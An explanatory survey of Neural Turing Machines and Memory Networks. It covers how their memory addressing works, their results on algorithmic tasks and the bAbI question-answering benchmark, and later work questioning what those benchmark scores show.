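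A write head also emits an erase vector $e_t$, whose entries lie between 0 and 1, and an add vector $a_t$. It changes each slot in two steps, which Graves and colleagues modelled on the forget gate and input gate of the LSTM:

$$\tilde{M}_t(i) = M_{t-1}(i)\,[1 - w_t(i)\, e_t], \qquad M_t(i) = \tilde{M}_t(i) + w_t(i)\, a_t$$

The multiplication works entry by entry. Suppose a slot holds (0.8, 0.2) and the head gives it a weight of 0.9, with an erase vector of (1, 0) and an add vector of (0.5, 0). Erasing lowers the first entry from 0.8 to 0.08, and adding raises it to 0.53. The second entry stays at 0.2, so a head can replace part of a slot and keep the rest. With a weight of 0.01, the slot would hardly change, ending up as (0.797, 0.2).

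An NTM can have several heads. If it has several write heads, they all erase before any of them adds, and the order of the heads makes no difference.

Graves and colleagues compare the memory to a computer's RAM, and the hidden state of an LSTM controller to the registers in its processor. A feedforward controller has no state of its own, though it can imitate one by reading and writing the same slot at every step. Its use of memory is usually easier to interpret, but the number of read heads limits how many stored vectors it can work with at a time. With one read head it can transform a single vector, and it needs two to combine or compare a pair. An LSTM controller avoids this limit because it can keep a vector from an earlier step.

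### How a head chooses its slots

A head works out its weights afresh at every step, starting with a search by content. The controller emits a query $q_t$ and a positive number $\beta_t$, the strength, and the head computes

$$w^c_t(i) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta_t \cos(q_t, M_t(i))\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\beta_t \cos(q_t, M_t(j))\right)}$$

Here cos is the cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It lies between −1 and 1, so without the strength a softmax could not single out one slot in a large memory. If one of 128 slots matches the query perfectly and the others have a cosine of 0, the matching slot gets a weight of only 0.02 with a strength of 1, 0.54 with a strength of 5, and 0.994 with a strength of 10.

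Next, a gate $g_t$ between 0 and 1 mixes the result with the weights that the same head used at the previous step:

$$w^g_t = g_t\, w^c_t + (1 - g_t)\, w_{t-1}$$

A gate of 1 uses only the new search, and a gate of 0 ignores it and starts from where the head was.

The head can then move. The controller emits a set of shift weights $s_t$, which add up to 1 and state how much of the focus should move by each allowed distance, for example one slot back, none, or one slot forward. The new weight of a slot collects whatever its neighbours pass on to it:

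$$\tilde{w}_t(i) = \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} w^g_t(j)\, s_t(i - j)$$

The $N$ slots form a ring, so a step forward from the last slot leads to the first. Graves and colleagues also tried a controller that outputs a single number for the shift. For example, a value of 6.7 gives a weight of 0.3 to a shift of six slots and 0.7 to a shift of seven.

Finally, the head raises every weight to a power $\gamma_t$ of at least 1 and rescales the results to add up to 1:

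$$w_t(i) = \frac{1}{Z_t}\,\tilde{w}_t(i)^{\gamma_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_k \tilde{w}_t(k)^{\gamma_t}$$

This is called sharpening, because it moves weight from the weaker slots to the stronger ones.

With 20 numbers per slot and shifts of at most one position, the controller sends a read head 26 numbers at each step: 20 for the query, three for the shift weights, and one each for the strength, the gate and the power. It sends a write head 40 more for the erase and add vectors.

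Moving by position is useful when the contents of a slot are arbitrary. A procedure that multiplies $x$ by $y$ has to work whatever the two values are, so it needs to find them by where they are stored. Content search is the more general method in principle, since a slot could contain a label for its own position, but the network would have to learn to write and use such labels. With both methods available, a head can operate in three ways:

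| Use | Gate | Shift | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 1 | None | Find the slot that resembles the query |
| Search, then move | 1 | One slot or more | Find the start of a block and read an item inside it |
| Move only | 0 | The same at each step | Go through a list in order |

An attention head in a transformer performs something close to the search, but it does not start from its own previous weights.

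The shift can spread a head's weight over neighbouring slots, which Graves and colleagues illustrate with shift weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If a head has all its weight on one slot and is supposed to stay there, the shift leaves 0.8 on that slot and puts 0.1 on each neighbour. Sharpening with a power of 2 squares these to 0.64, 0.01 and 0.01, and dividing by their sum of 0.66 restores the centre to 0.97. Without sharpening, a second shift would leave 0.66 at the centre, and ten shifts would leave 0.29. If the head sharpens after every shift, the centre settles at about 0.96.

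Yang and Rush (2016), in *Lie-Access Neural Turing Machines*, attribute the problem to soft shifts generally having no inverse. On an ordinary tape, a step left undoes a step right, but if a soft step right has spread the weight over three slots, a soft step left spreads it further. Sharpening corrects this only when one slot has clearly more weight than the others. If the weight is split evenly between two slots, it stays split, because raising equal weights to the same power leaves them equal.

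### The five tasks and the size of the networks

Graves and colleagues tested the design on five tasks with artificial data. In each case they compared an NTM with a feedforward controller, an NTM with an LSTM controller, and an ordinary LSTM with three layers. All the NTMs had a memory of 128 slots with 20 numbers each. The table shows the number of trained weights in each network:

| Task | NTM, feedforward controller | NTM, LSTM controller | LSTM alone |
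|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 17,162 | 67,561 | 1,352,969 |
| Repeat copy | 16,712 | 66,111 | 5,312,007 |
| Associative recall | 146,845 | 70,330 | 1,344,518 |
| Dynamic n-grams | 14,656 | 61,749 | 331,905 |
| Priority sort | 508,305 | 269,038 | 384,424 |

The LSTM had about 79 times as many weights as the smallest NTM that outperformed it on copying, and more than 300 times as many on repeat copying. So the NTM's advantage on these tasks did not come from having more weights. On sorting, however, the NTM with a feedforward controller had more weights than the LSTM.

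Graves and colleagues did not publish their code, and their description left several choices open, such as what the memory contains at the start. In *Implementing Neural Turing Machines*, Collier and Beel (2018) found that these choices had a large effect on whether an NTM learned at all, and some other implementations broke down during training. They repeated the first three tasks with their own implementation, training each network ten times. Their NTM learned to copy four to five times as fast as an LSTM and to repeat copy 1.44 times as fast. The LSTM did not succeed at associative recall in the time allowed. These results agree well with the original results.

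### Copying a list

In the copy task, the network receives a list of random eight-bit vectors followed by an end marker, then has to reproduce the list. It gets no input while it answers, so it has to recall the whole list from memory. The training lists had between 1 and 20 vectors. Both kinds of NTM learned much faster than the LSTM and reached a lower error.

Graves and colleagues then tested the networks on lists of 10, 20, 30, 50 and 120 vectors. The NTM copied lists of up to 50 with very few mistakes. On the list of 120 it made a few more small errors and one serious one, where it output the same vector twice and so produced every later vector one place too late. The copy looks nearly right but scores poorly, because the task compares each output with the vector that belongs in that place, and random vectors agree on only about half their bits. If the repetition came halfway through,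 for example, roughly 240 of the remaining 480 bits would be wrong.

The LSTM copied lists of up to 20 items almost perfectly but failed on longer ones. The longer the list, the fewer items at the start it copied correctly. Lack of capacity probably doesn't explain the failure, at least at 30 items, since that list contains 240 bits and the network had 768 hidden units.

To find out what the NTM had learned, Graves and colleagues plotted the weights of its heads and the vectors that it wrote and read during one test list. At each step, nearly all the weight was on a single slot, and the focus moved along by one slot at a time. The read head later visited the same slots in the same order, and the vectors that it read matched those that the write head had added. They concluded that the network was following this procedure:

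1. Move to a starting slot.
2. Write each incoming vector to the current slot and move forward one slot, until the end marker arrives.
3. Go back to the starting slot.
4. Read the current slot, output its contents and move forward one slot, over and over.

This is roughly how a programmer would copy a list in a low-level language. The jump back to the start uses the search by content, and every other move uses the shift.

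The plots show what the network did on one list, which doesn't prove that it would do the same on every list. But its results on long lists support this reading, since a network that kept a separate place for each of positions 1 to 20 would have failed at 21. The duplicated vector is also consistent with it, because a read head that failed to move forward once would output one vector twice and then continue in order.

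The duplication was a fault of one trained network and does not seem inherent in the design. Janez Aleš (2016), in *Neural Turing Machines: Convergence of Copy Tasks*, trained the same architecture on lists of up to 20 vectors and tested it on 10,000 lists of 120. Only 36 copies contained an error, in each case a single wrong bit. Le, Tran and Venkatesh (2019), in *Neural Stored-program Memory*, trained five NTMs, and the best made no errors on lists of 120. In a harder version, with training lists of up to 40 vectors and a memory of 256 slots, their best NTM averaged 16 wrong bits on lists of 200.

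### Copying a list several times

In the repeat copy task, the input also includes the number of copies the network should produce. The network has to emit an end marker after the last copy, so it needs to keep count. Graves and colleagues wanted to see if it could learn a simple nested procedure, a loop with the copying routine inside. In training, the length of the lists and the number of repeats both ranged from 1 to 10.

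The NTM learned faster, but the LSTM also solved the training task perfectly. This surprised Graves and colleagues, who put the LSTM's success down to the shorter lists and the larger network. The LSTM failed when they doubled either the length of the list or the number of repeats. The NTM copied lists of 20 almost perfectly. When asked for 20 repeats, it went on copying fairly accurately but did not keep track of the number of repeats, and after the eleventh it emitted the end marker at the end of every copy.

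Graves and colleagues blamed the way the number of repeats was given to the network. It was a single value, scaled so that the values in the training examples had mean 0 and variance 1, and 20 repeats gave a value larger than any in training. A network can easily learn to handle such values correctly within the training range without learning to count down from them.

Aleš's results complicate this explanation. He tested 10,000 lists in each of three conditions:

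| Length of list | Repeats | Outputs with at least one wrong bit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 78 |
| 20 | 20 | 104 |
| 10 | 20 | 4,418 |

If the network simply couldn't deal with the number 20, it should have done badly in both conditions with 20 repeats, yet nearly all the errors came with the short lists. Some of the difficulty may therefore lie in how the network returns to the start of the list. Le and colleagues got much worse results than Aleš. When they drew both lengths and repeats from 10 to 20, their best NTM got 405 bits wrong per sequence, out of perhaps 1,800. What an NTM learns on this task seems to depend a lot on the training run.

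The procedure resembles the one for copying, but repeats the reading part in a loop. In the plots, the read head visits one extra slot between copies, which seems to send it back to the start of the list. Graves and colleagues compare this to a *goto* statement, which makes a program jump to another line.

### Finding the next item

Associative recall tests whether the network can follow a link from one stored item to another. Each item is three six-bit vectors with a marker on either side. The network receives two to six items, then sees one of them again and must output the item that came after it.

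The NTM's loss was close to zero within about 30,000 training sequences, while the LSTM's had still not reached zero after a million. The NTM with a feedforward controller learned fastest. It was also nearly perfect on sequences of up to 12 items, twice the longest in training, and its average loss at 15 items was below one bit per sequence. Random guessing would give a loss of 18 bits, one for each bit of the answer.

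In the plots for this task, the read head jumped straight to the three slots that held the answer, which was puzzling at first because nothing in the question resembles the answer. Graves and colleagues found the explanation in the write head, which wrote a different vector at each step where only a marker came in. These vectors were compressed summaries of the item that had just ended. When the question arrives, the controller computes the same kind of summary for it and searches the memory for a match. The search query it emitted matched the summary it had stored for that item.

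A shift by one slot then takes the read head to the answer. The write head moves one slot per step, so the slot after the summary of item 2 contains the first vector of item 3, and the other two vectors follow. The network has in effect built an index, which it uses by combining the search with the shift. This is better evidence of a learned procedure than the copying result, because the inputs contain no summaries and nobody told the network to make them.

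The procedure does not always work well on longer lists. Le and colleagues tested their best NTM, which had a single head, on 6 to 20 items and found an average of 7.7 wrong bits per answer. If their answers had 18 bits, as in the original task, random guessing would get nine wrong on average. The feedforward NTM in the original experiment had four heads, so differences in the controller and the number of heads may explain part of the gap between the two results.

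### Keeping counts and sorting

In the dynamic n-grams task, the network reads a string of 200 bits one at a time and predicts the next bit at each step. The chance that the next bit is a 1 depends on the previous five bits, according to a table of 32 probabilities, one for each possible five-bit sequence. Every string has its own random table, so the network has to infer the probabilities as it reads.

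The best possible prediction is known. If the current five bits have occurred before in the string, and a 1 followed $N_1$ times and a 0 followed $N_0$ times, the probability of a 1 is

$$P = \frac{N_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}}{N_1 + N_0 + 1}$$

Three 1s and one 0 therefore give 0.7, and with no previous cases the answer is 0.5. The NTM did slightly but significantly better than the LSTM, though it never quite reached this optimum.

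Whenever the same five bits came up, the read head went to the same slot, and one step later the write head updated that slot. The vectors it added after a 0 were roughly the opposite of those it added after a 1. Graves and colleagues took this to mean that the network was keeping a count for each context. They traced one bad prediction to a read from the wrong slot. The last five bits had been 01101, but the network seemed to have looked up the entry for 01111.

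In the priority sort task, the network received 20 random vectors, each with a priority between −1 and 1, and had to output the 16 with the highest priorities, in order. Graves and colleagues chose 16 to see whether the network would use heap sort, which arranges items in a tree, here with four levels. Both kinds of NTM clearly beat the LSTM. The version with a feedforward controller needed eight read heads and eight write heads to perform best, possibly because sorting is hard for a controller that can only transform one vector per read head. The version with an LSTM controller used five of each.

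Graves and colleagues suspected that the network used a vector's priority to decide where in memory to write it, so they fitted a straight line to the priorities and the slots. The line closely predicted the slots that the network used. A vector with a priority of 0.5 goes about a quarter of the way along the range of slots in use, and one with a priority of 0 goes halfway. Reading the slots in order then gives a sorted list. The network learned this method rather than heap sort. Chris Olah and Shan Carter remark in *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) that NTMs "kind of cheat" at sorting.

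This method never compares two vectors. It works because the priorities are spread evenly over a range that is the same in every example. If the range changed, the method would put vectors in the wrong places. Close priorities are also a problem. If 20 random priorities each went to the nearest of 128 evenly spaced slots, at least two vectors would share a slot in about four lists out of five. Graves and colleagues don't explain how the network handles these collisions. They also report no tests on longer inputs for either sorting or n-grams, so these two tasks provide less evidence than the others about whether the network learned a general procedure.

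### Was moving by position essential?

Graves and colleagues wrote that building in location-based addressing "proved essential for some forms of generalisation". They gave no figures for an NTM without it, so the claim rests on their account of how the copying procedure works. The vectors in the list are random, so one vector gives no clue to the next, and a head that can only search by content has nothing to search for. The network could store a label with each vector and search for the labels in turn, but it would then need labels for positions 21 to 120, which it never had to produce in training. A shift from the previous position works the same way at slot 100 as at slot 10.

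Later experiments support the claim for some tasks and not for others. Yang and Rush compared a memory that could only search by content with a much simplified NTM that could also shift and sharpen. They tested both on inputs up to twice as long as those in training, and the shift gave little advantage on most of their tasks. Both memories did almost perfectly on repeat copying after enough training. However, each slot in these memories had a separate key, where the controller could easily store a label for the position.

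Rae, Hunt and colleagues (2016), in *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes*, built a model without shifts. It learned associative recall on sequences of up to 10,000 steps and then handled sequences of 200,000. But in their version of the task, the model has to return the value paired with a given key rather than the next item in a list, so order matters less.

The shift made hardly any difference on questions about short stories. Gulcehre, Chandar and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamic Neural Turing Machine with Continuous and Discrete Addressing Schemes*, tested NTMs on bAbI, a Facebook set of 20 types of simple question. The NTM with both content search and the shift got 31.4% of the answers wrong, and the NTM with content search alone got 33.6% wrong. The two were almost equal when each head could access the memory three times per step.

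So the claim looks right for tasks such as copying, which require going through arbitrary data in order, but doubtful as a general statement about memory. For algorithmic tasks, the shift may even be the more important half of the design, since *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (Faria and Candido Junior, 2026) presents a parallel version of the NTM that keeps the shift and drops the content search.

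### Small tasks and a small memory

Graves and colleagues called their experiments preliminary. All the data were artificial, and the longest list nearly filled the memory. With more than 128 vectors, the write head would have gone round the ring and overwritten the start of the list. Enlarging the memory would not add any weights to the network, but training would need much more computer memory, because it has to keep a copy of the NTM's whole memory for each step. Rae and colleagues found that, for sequences of 100 steps, an NTM with 64 slots needed about 30 megabytes and one with 64,000 slots needed 29 gigabytes.

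Zhang, Yu and Zhou (2015) found in *Structured Memory for Neural Turing Machines* that the NTM often converged well with a small memory but had trouble converging with a large one, with sudden jumps in the test error.

Each of the original networks learned one task, and its procedure was fixed in the weights of its controller. The repeat copy task was motivated by the hope that a network could run any routine it already knew inside a loop, but nobody had tested this with a routine learned beforehand. Le and colleagues came closer by combining tasks, so that a network had to copy one list and then do another task, such as associative recall, on a second list. The NTM could learn copying and associative recall separately but not this combination. When copying was combined with repeat copying, the NTM used the reading pattern for repeat copying throughout.

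Writing to memory may be the hardest part for an NTM to learn. On the bAbI questions, the NTM was only a little better than an ordinary LSTM, which got 36.4% wrong. The end-to-end memory network of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, which stores each sentence of the story as it arrives and never changes it, got 4.2% wrong. Gulcehre and colleagues attributed the gap to the difficulty of learning to store and manipulate a complex input. They thought this was also why researchers had used Memory Networks more often than NTMs for realistic tasks.

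## Memory Networks, 2014 to 2016

Neural Turing Machines struggled to learn what to write, a problem that Memory Networks largely avoid. Shortly before the Neural Turing Machine appeared, Weston, Chopra and Bordes (2014) described in *Memory Networks* a model that stores each incoming sentence in the next empty slot and does not change it afterward. The model learns how to find the right sentences again. They wanted to answer questions about stories and large collections of facts. They pointed out that copying and sorting need more complex models than theirs, but that programmers already know algorithms for those tasks, whereas nobody has one for understanding language.

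### Two searches for the milk

A Memory Network has a memory and four components. The input component, I, turns incoming text into an internal representation. The generalisation component, G, updates the memory and could in principle compress or reorganise old entries. The output component, O, searches the memory for entries relevant to a question, and the response component, R, turns the results into an answer. In the version Weston and colleagues built, G only stores sentences, so nearly all the learning takes place in O and R.

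One of their stories goes like this:

1. Joe goes to the kitchen.
2. Fred goes to the kitchen.
3. Joe picks up the milk.
4. Joe travels to the office.
5. Joe leaves the milk.
6. Joe goes to the bathroom.

The question is where the milk is now. The O component scores every slot against the question $x$ and takes the one with the highest score:

$$o_1 = \arg\max_i\, s_O(x, m_i)$$

Here $m_i$ is the sentence in slot $i$ and $s_O$ is the scoring function. This is hard access. The component then searches again, using the question and the first result together:

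$$o_2 = \arg\max_i\, s_O([x, m_{o_1}], m_i)$$

The first search returns sentence 5, in which Joe leaves the milk. That sentence doesn't name a place, but it mentions Joe, which leads the second search to sentence 4, in which Joe travels to the office. The R component then scores every word in the vocabulary against the question and both sentences, and "office" gets the highest score. A read whose result shapes the next read is called a hop, so this model makes two hops.

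To score a pair of texts, the model adds up the learned vectors of the words in each text and takes the dot product of the two sums. Each word has three vectors, one for when it appears in the question, one for sentences the model has already retrieved, and one for candidate sentences.

Adding up word vectors loses all information about order, which the second search needs. Sentences 1, 4 and 6 all put Joe somewhere, and only their order in the story shows which one matters. Weston and colleagues therefore had the model compare candidates two at a time, with extra inputs indicating which of the texts is older. The model can then reject the bathroom, because Joe went there after leaving the milk, and choose the office over the kitchen, because he went there later.

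Hard access blocks gradients, so training relied on labels showing which sentences support each answer. The loss for the first search is

$$\sum_{\bar f \neq m_{o_1}} \max\left(0,\ \gamma - s_O(x, m_{o_1}) + s_O(x, \bar f)\right)$$

where $m_{o_1}$ is the labelled sentence, $\bar f$ is any other sentence and $\gamma$ is a margin, set to 0.1 in the story experiments. If the right sentence scores 0.80 and a wrong one 0.75, the loss is 0.05, and training pushes the two scores apart. A wrong sentence with a score of 0.60 is already far enough behind and adds nothing. The second search and the choice of answer word have losses of the same form. In training, the second search always starts from the correct first sentence, so an error in the first search doesn't disrupt it.

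### Fourteen million facts and a simulated world

The first test was at large scale, with a memory of 14 million facts that software had extracted from web pages, such as (milne, authored, winnie-the-pooh). The Memory Network ranked candidate answers to a set of questions. Several existing systems had supplied the candidates, and people had marked them as right or wrong. The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of returned answers that are right with the share of right answers returned, on a scale from 0 to 1. One version of the network used only the learned vectors, and another also counted exact word matches, which the vectors tend to lose.

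Scoring 14 million facts for every question is slow, so Weston and colleagues tried two ways of narrowing the search. The first scored only facts that share a word with the question. The second grouped the word vectors into 1,000 clusters, so that words with similar meanings tended to fall together, and scored only facts with a word from the same cluster as a word in the question.

| Facts searched | Number | F1, vectors only | F1, with word matches |
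|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14 million | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Same cluster | 177,000 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Shared word | 13,000 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

Clustering made the search about 80 times as fast with little loss of accuracy. Requiring a shared word made it about 1,000 times as fast, but missed matching facts that were worded differently.

An earlier model based on word vectors had scored 0.73 on this test, so the gain came from the word matches. The test used just one hop, so it shows that a learned search can work with millions of slots but does not test whether the model can chain facts together.

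Another advantage of a table of facts is that people can add to it after training. In *Large-scale Simple Question Answering with Memory Networks*, Bordes, Usunier and colleagues (2015) trained a one-hop Memory Network on questions about Freebase, a large database of human-checked facts. They then added millions of facts from Reverb, a much messier collection. The model could answer questions from the new facts without retraining, and it beat some systems designed for Reverb. The researchers could match only 17% of Reverb's entities to Freebase entries and represented the rest by their words alone.

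The second test of Weston, Chopra and Bordes did require chaining. It used a small simulation in which four characters move between five rooms and pick up or drop three objects, and a simple grammar turned the events into text. Training used 7,000 statements and 3,000 questions. In the easy setting, the latest sentence mentioned the person or object in question. In the hard setting, that mention could be up to five sentences earlier. The other sentences needed for an answer could be as many as 65 sentences back.

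| Model | People, easy | People and objects, easy | People, hard | People and objects, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 60.9% | 27.9% | 23.8% | 17.8% |
| LSTM | 64.8% | 49.1% | 35.2% | 29.0% |
| Memory Network, one hop | 60.2% | 42.5% | 60.8% | 44.4% |
| Memory Network, two hops | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |

Guessing among five rooms would give about 20% accuracy, so in the hardest setting the plain recurrent network learned nothing useful and the LSTM not much more. Adding a second hop raised the Memory Network's accuracy from 44.4% to 99.9%. The comparison with the LSTM is less fair, because the Memory Network learned from labelled supporting facts, which an LSTM cannot easily use. The test stories also came from the same simulation as the training stories.

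The simulation's vocabulary was tiny, so Weston and colleagues also tested the model on new words. They represented an unknown word by the words that had appeared to its left and right, and trained the model to use this context by sometimes treating known words as unknown. The model then correctly answered questions about a short story based on *The Lord of the Rings*, in which Frodo drops the ring at Mount Doom, although most of the names had not appeared in training.

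### Soft retrieval in several hops

Most question-answering datasets include answers but don't label the supporting facts. The End-to-End Memory Network of Sukhbaatar and colleagues can learn from these datasets because it replaces each hard choice of a memory with a softmax.

The model gives each sentence two vectors. Using one table of word vectors, $A$, it adds up the words of sentence $i$ to get $m_i$, which serves as the key. Using a second table, $C$, it gets $c_i$, which serves as the value. A third table, $B$, turns the question into a query $u$. One hop is then a soft read, followed by an update of the query:

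$$p_i = \text{softmax}(u \cdot m_i), \qquad o = \sum_i p_i\, c_i, \qquad u' = u + o$$

Separate vectors let the model use different information from a sentence for matching and for answering. "John moved to the hallway" should match a search for John but contribute the hallway to the answer. Adding the result to the query lets the next hop search for a match to the question and the retrieved sentence together, like the second search of the original Memory Network. After the last hop, the model multiplies $u'$ by a final matrix $W$ and applies a softmax over the vocabulary to get the answer.

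If each hop had its own key table and value table, a model with three hops would have six tables. Sukhbaatar and colleagues reduced this number in two ways. In the first, each hop's value table is also the next hop's key table. In the second, all hops share the same two tables, which makes the model a recurrent network whose steps are hops rather than words.

Sums of word vectors again ignore word order. Someone who asks what is north of the bedroom uses the same words as someone who asks what the bedroom is north of, but the answers differ. Sukhbaatar and colleagues therefore multiplied entry $k$ of the vector for word $j$ by

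$$l_{kj} = \left(1 - \frac{j}{J}\right) - \frac{k}{d}\left(1 - \frac{2j}{J}\right)$$

where $J$ is the number of words in the sentence and $d$ is the number of entries in the vector. In the first entries of the sentence vector, early words count most, and in the last entries late words do. On the task with questions like these, this position encoding cut the error from 32.0% to 3.8%.

The model also needs information about the order of the sentences, so it adds to each key and value a learned vector that depends on how far the sentence comes before the question. During training, Sukhbaatar and colleagues inserted some empty slots at random so that the model would rely less on exact distances.

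Training the model in "End-To-End Memory Networks" often got stuck. A technique called linear start helped by leaving the softmax out of every hop at first and restoring it once progress stopped. It cut the error on basic induction questions from over 50% to 1.6%. Results still varied a lot between runs, so the paper reports the run with the lowest training error out of ten for each model.

### The bAbI tasks

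To compare such models, Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, created the 20 bAbI tasks. They compared them to the tests that programmers write for software, where each test checks one thing as simply as possible. A simulation like a text adventure game produced the stories and the answers, with a vocabulary of about 150 words. Some of the tasks look like this:

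| Task | Story | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Daniel picks up a football and drops it, then takes the milk and an apple. | How many objects is Daniel holding? | two |
| Basic induction | Lily is a swan. Lily is white. Greg is a swan. | What color is Greg? | white |
| Positional reasoning | The triangle is to the right of the blue square. The red square is on top of the blue square. | Is the red square to the left of the triangle? | yes |
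| Path finding | The kitchen is north of the hallway. The den is east of the hallway. | How do you go from den to kitchen? | west, north |

A model passes a task if it answers at least 95% of 1,000 test questions correctly, a threshold that Weston and colleagues called arbitrary. With the standard 1,000 training questions per task, an LSTM had a mean accuracy of 49% and the original Memory Network 75%. Weston and colleagues then extended the Memory Network so that it could vary its number of hops, account for short word sequences and use a nonlinear scoring function. This version, still using labelled supporting facts, reached 93% and passed 16 tasks. The original had failed even on yes/no questions because its linear score could not represent an interaction between the question, the fact and the answer.

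Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained their model on all 20 tasks together, without labels, and varied the number of hops. The table shows the mean error:

| Model | 1,000 training questions per task | 10,000 training questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 51.3% | 36.4% |
| Memory Network without labels | 40.2% | 39.2% |
| End-to-end, one hop | 25.8% | 24.5% |
| End-to-end, two hops | 15.6% | 10.9% |
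| End-to-end, three hops | 13.3% | 7.9% |
| Memory Network with labels | 6.7% | 3.2% |

The Memory Network trained without labels still made hard choices among memories and used shared words as a heuristic for finding the supporting facts. It performed badly and barely improved with ten times as much data, which suggests that the soft read accounts for much of the gain.

Extra hops helped most clearly on questions that require two supporting facts. With one hop, the model got 62% of them wrong however much training data it had. With two hops and the larger training set, it got 1.3% wrong. A third hop added little, even on questions with three supporting facts, where it reduced the error from 15.8% to 14.0%.

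The weights show that the hops can follow a chain of sentences without labels. In one story, John takes the milk and later moves to the hallway, and the question is where the milk is. The first hop put a weight of 0.88 on the sentence about taking the milk, the second put all its weight on that same sentence, and the third put all its weight on the sentence about moving to the hallway.

Path finding remained almost unsolved on the small training set. Every version of the end-to-end model got more than 80% of the questions wrong, and even the model with labels got 64% wrong. With 10,000 training questions, a larger end-to-end model with a nonlinear step after each hop got only 2.3% wrong, but the same change made the model fail basic induction, with an error of 51.8%. Weston and colleagues had suspected that path finding and positional reasoning require a general search algorithm built into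 the model, which now looks too pessimistic for path finding.

Since the end-to-end model needs no labels, Sukhbaatar and colleagues could also train it to predict the next word in ordinary text. Each of up to 200 preceding words gets its own memory slot, and a constant vector replaces the question. They evaluated the model by perplexity, which is lower for better models. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 100 equally likely words.

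On Penn Treebank, a collection of about a million words, the model reached a perplexity of 111, against 115 for a tuned LSTM. On Text8, a larger sample of Wikipedia, it reached 147 against 154. More hops helped here too, lowering perplexity on Text8 from 187 with two hops to 147 with seven. The gains over the LSTMs are modest, and the Text8 result comes from a single training run. Much larger LSTMs held the record at the time.

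### How much a bAbI score shows

Weston and colleagues wrote that a model could pass all of the tasks and still be far from general reasoning, but that one that failed a task would probably also fail on real problems that need the same skill. They offered the tasks as a supplement to real data.

Later work has mostly confirmed that a high score proves little. Lee, He and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning in Vector Space*, solved the tasks almost perfectly with hand-written rules and suggested that the tasks might be much simpler than intended. In their system, a matrix records that one thing is in or with another, and multiplying two matrices chains the facts. If Mary has the football and Mary is in the garden, the product of the two matrices records that the football is in the garden. A companion paper, *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (2016), reports scores of 100% on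 18 tasks and at least 99.5% on the other two. The system did not learn to reason, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those of a Memory Network, but they show how few rules the stories require.

A network can also score well without using all of the information. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained a type of Memory Network on stories paired with random questions, so only the story could help. It still scored above 50% on 14 of the 20 tasks, including 86% on questions with two supporting facts. With the right questions but scrambled stories, it scored 91% on size reasoning, compared with 93% when both were intact, probably because objects kept similar relative sizes from story to story. The model did poorly on some tasks even with complete data. On questions with three supporting facts, it scored 39% with the right question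 and 60% with a random one, which suggests a failure in training as well as a flaw in the data.

*Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, the 2018 paper that introduced a set of science exam questions, warns that neural networks are very good at learning how a program generates questions, and gives bAbI as its example.

The most direct way to test whether models had learned the skills is to combine them. A model that can track objects and work out who "he" refers to should be able to do both in one story. In *Dyna-bAbI*, Tamari, Richardson and colleagues (2021) trained models on seven of the original tasks and tested them on new stories that mixed elements of all seven.

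| Model | Original tasks | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| EntNet, a memory model developed for bAbI | 96.8% | 22.2% |
| STM, the best model on bAbI at the time | 99.4% | 26.7% |
| T5, a general language model | 99.8% | 62.7% |

The three models look equally good on the original tasks, but their results on the combinations differ widely. T5's pretraining on a large amount of ordinary text seems to have helped more than a specialised memory.

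Much of the problem came from the training data. When Tamari and colleagues trained T5 on more varied stories, it answered 95.8% of the combined questions correctly, although it had fewer examples than before. With twelve tasks instead of seven, it reached 84.8%. They did not report this experiment for the memory models, so it's unclear how much of those models' failure was due to their architecture.

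They also checked whether bAbI ranks models in the same order as SQuAD, a set of questions that people wrote about Wikipedia passages. Across 20 models, the two rankings were almost unrelated, while rankings on the new combinations agreed closely with SQuAD's. A score on the original tasks is therefore weak evidence about performance on real text. Differences between versions of the same model are more informative, such as the effect of a second hop on questions with two supporting facts. Researchers still use the tasks. *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (2025), for instance, applies them to a system that combines a language model with learned logical rules.

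### Separate keys and values

*Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents* (Miller, Fisch and colleagues, 2016) applied Memory Networks to real text. The End-to-End Memory Network computes one vector for matching and another for output, both from the same sentence. A Key-Value Memory Network can compute the matching vector from one piece of content, the key, and the output vector from another, the value. For a database entry stating that Ridley Scott directed *Blade Runner*, the key contains the film and the relation "directed by", and the value contains the director. A second slot stores the entry in reverse, for questions about which films Scott directed.

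Answering a question takes three steps. First, an index picks out the slots whose keys share a reasonably rare word with the question. Second, the model compares the query $q$ with these keys and takes a soft read of the values:

$$p_i = \text{softmax}(q \cdot A k_i), \qquad o = \sum_i p_i\, A v_i$$

Here $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the word counts of the key and the value, and $A$ is a learned table of word vectors. Third, the model replaces the query with $R(q + o)$, where $R$ is a learned matrix that differs from hop to hop, and repeats the second step.

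For documents, the key is a seven-word window centered on a name and the value is that name, because the surrounding words are likely to resemble the question and the name is likely to be the answer. Additional slots pair each window with the title of the article, since the answer to "What did Harrison Ford star in?" may be the title of the page that mentions Ford. Accuracy on the validation questions was 52.4% with whole sentences, 66.8% with windows and their middle words, and 74.1% when titles were added.

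Miller and colleagues built WikiMovies, a set of about 100,000 questions about films that a model could answer from a curated database, from facts that software had extracted from Wikipedia, or from the Wikipedia text itself. The ordinary Memory Network in the comparison had to store each key and its value together in one slot.

| Source of facts | Memory Network | Key-Value Memory Network |
|---|---|---|
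| Curated database | 78.5% | 93.9% |
| Automatically extracted facts | 63.4% | 68.3% |
| Wikipedia text | 69.9% | 76.2% |

Separating keys from values improved results with every source, and reading the text directly worked better than first extracting facts from it. However, a model that only learned to associate questions with answers, without looking anything up, scored 54.4%, so the memory contributed less than the table suggests.

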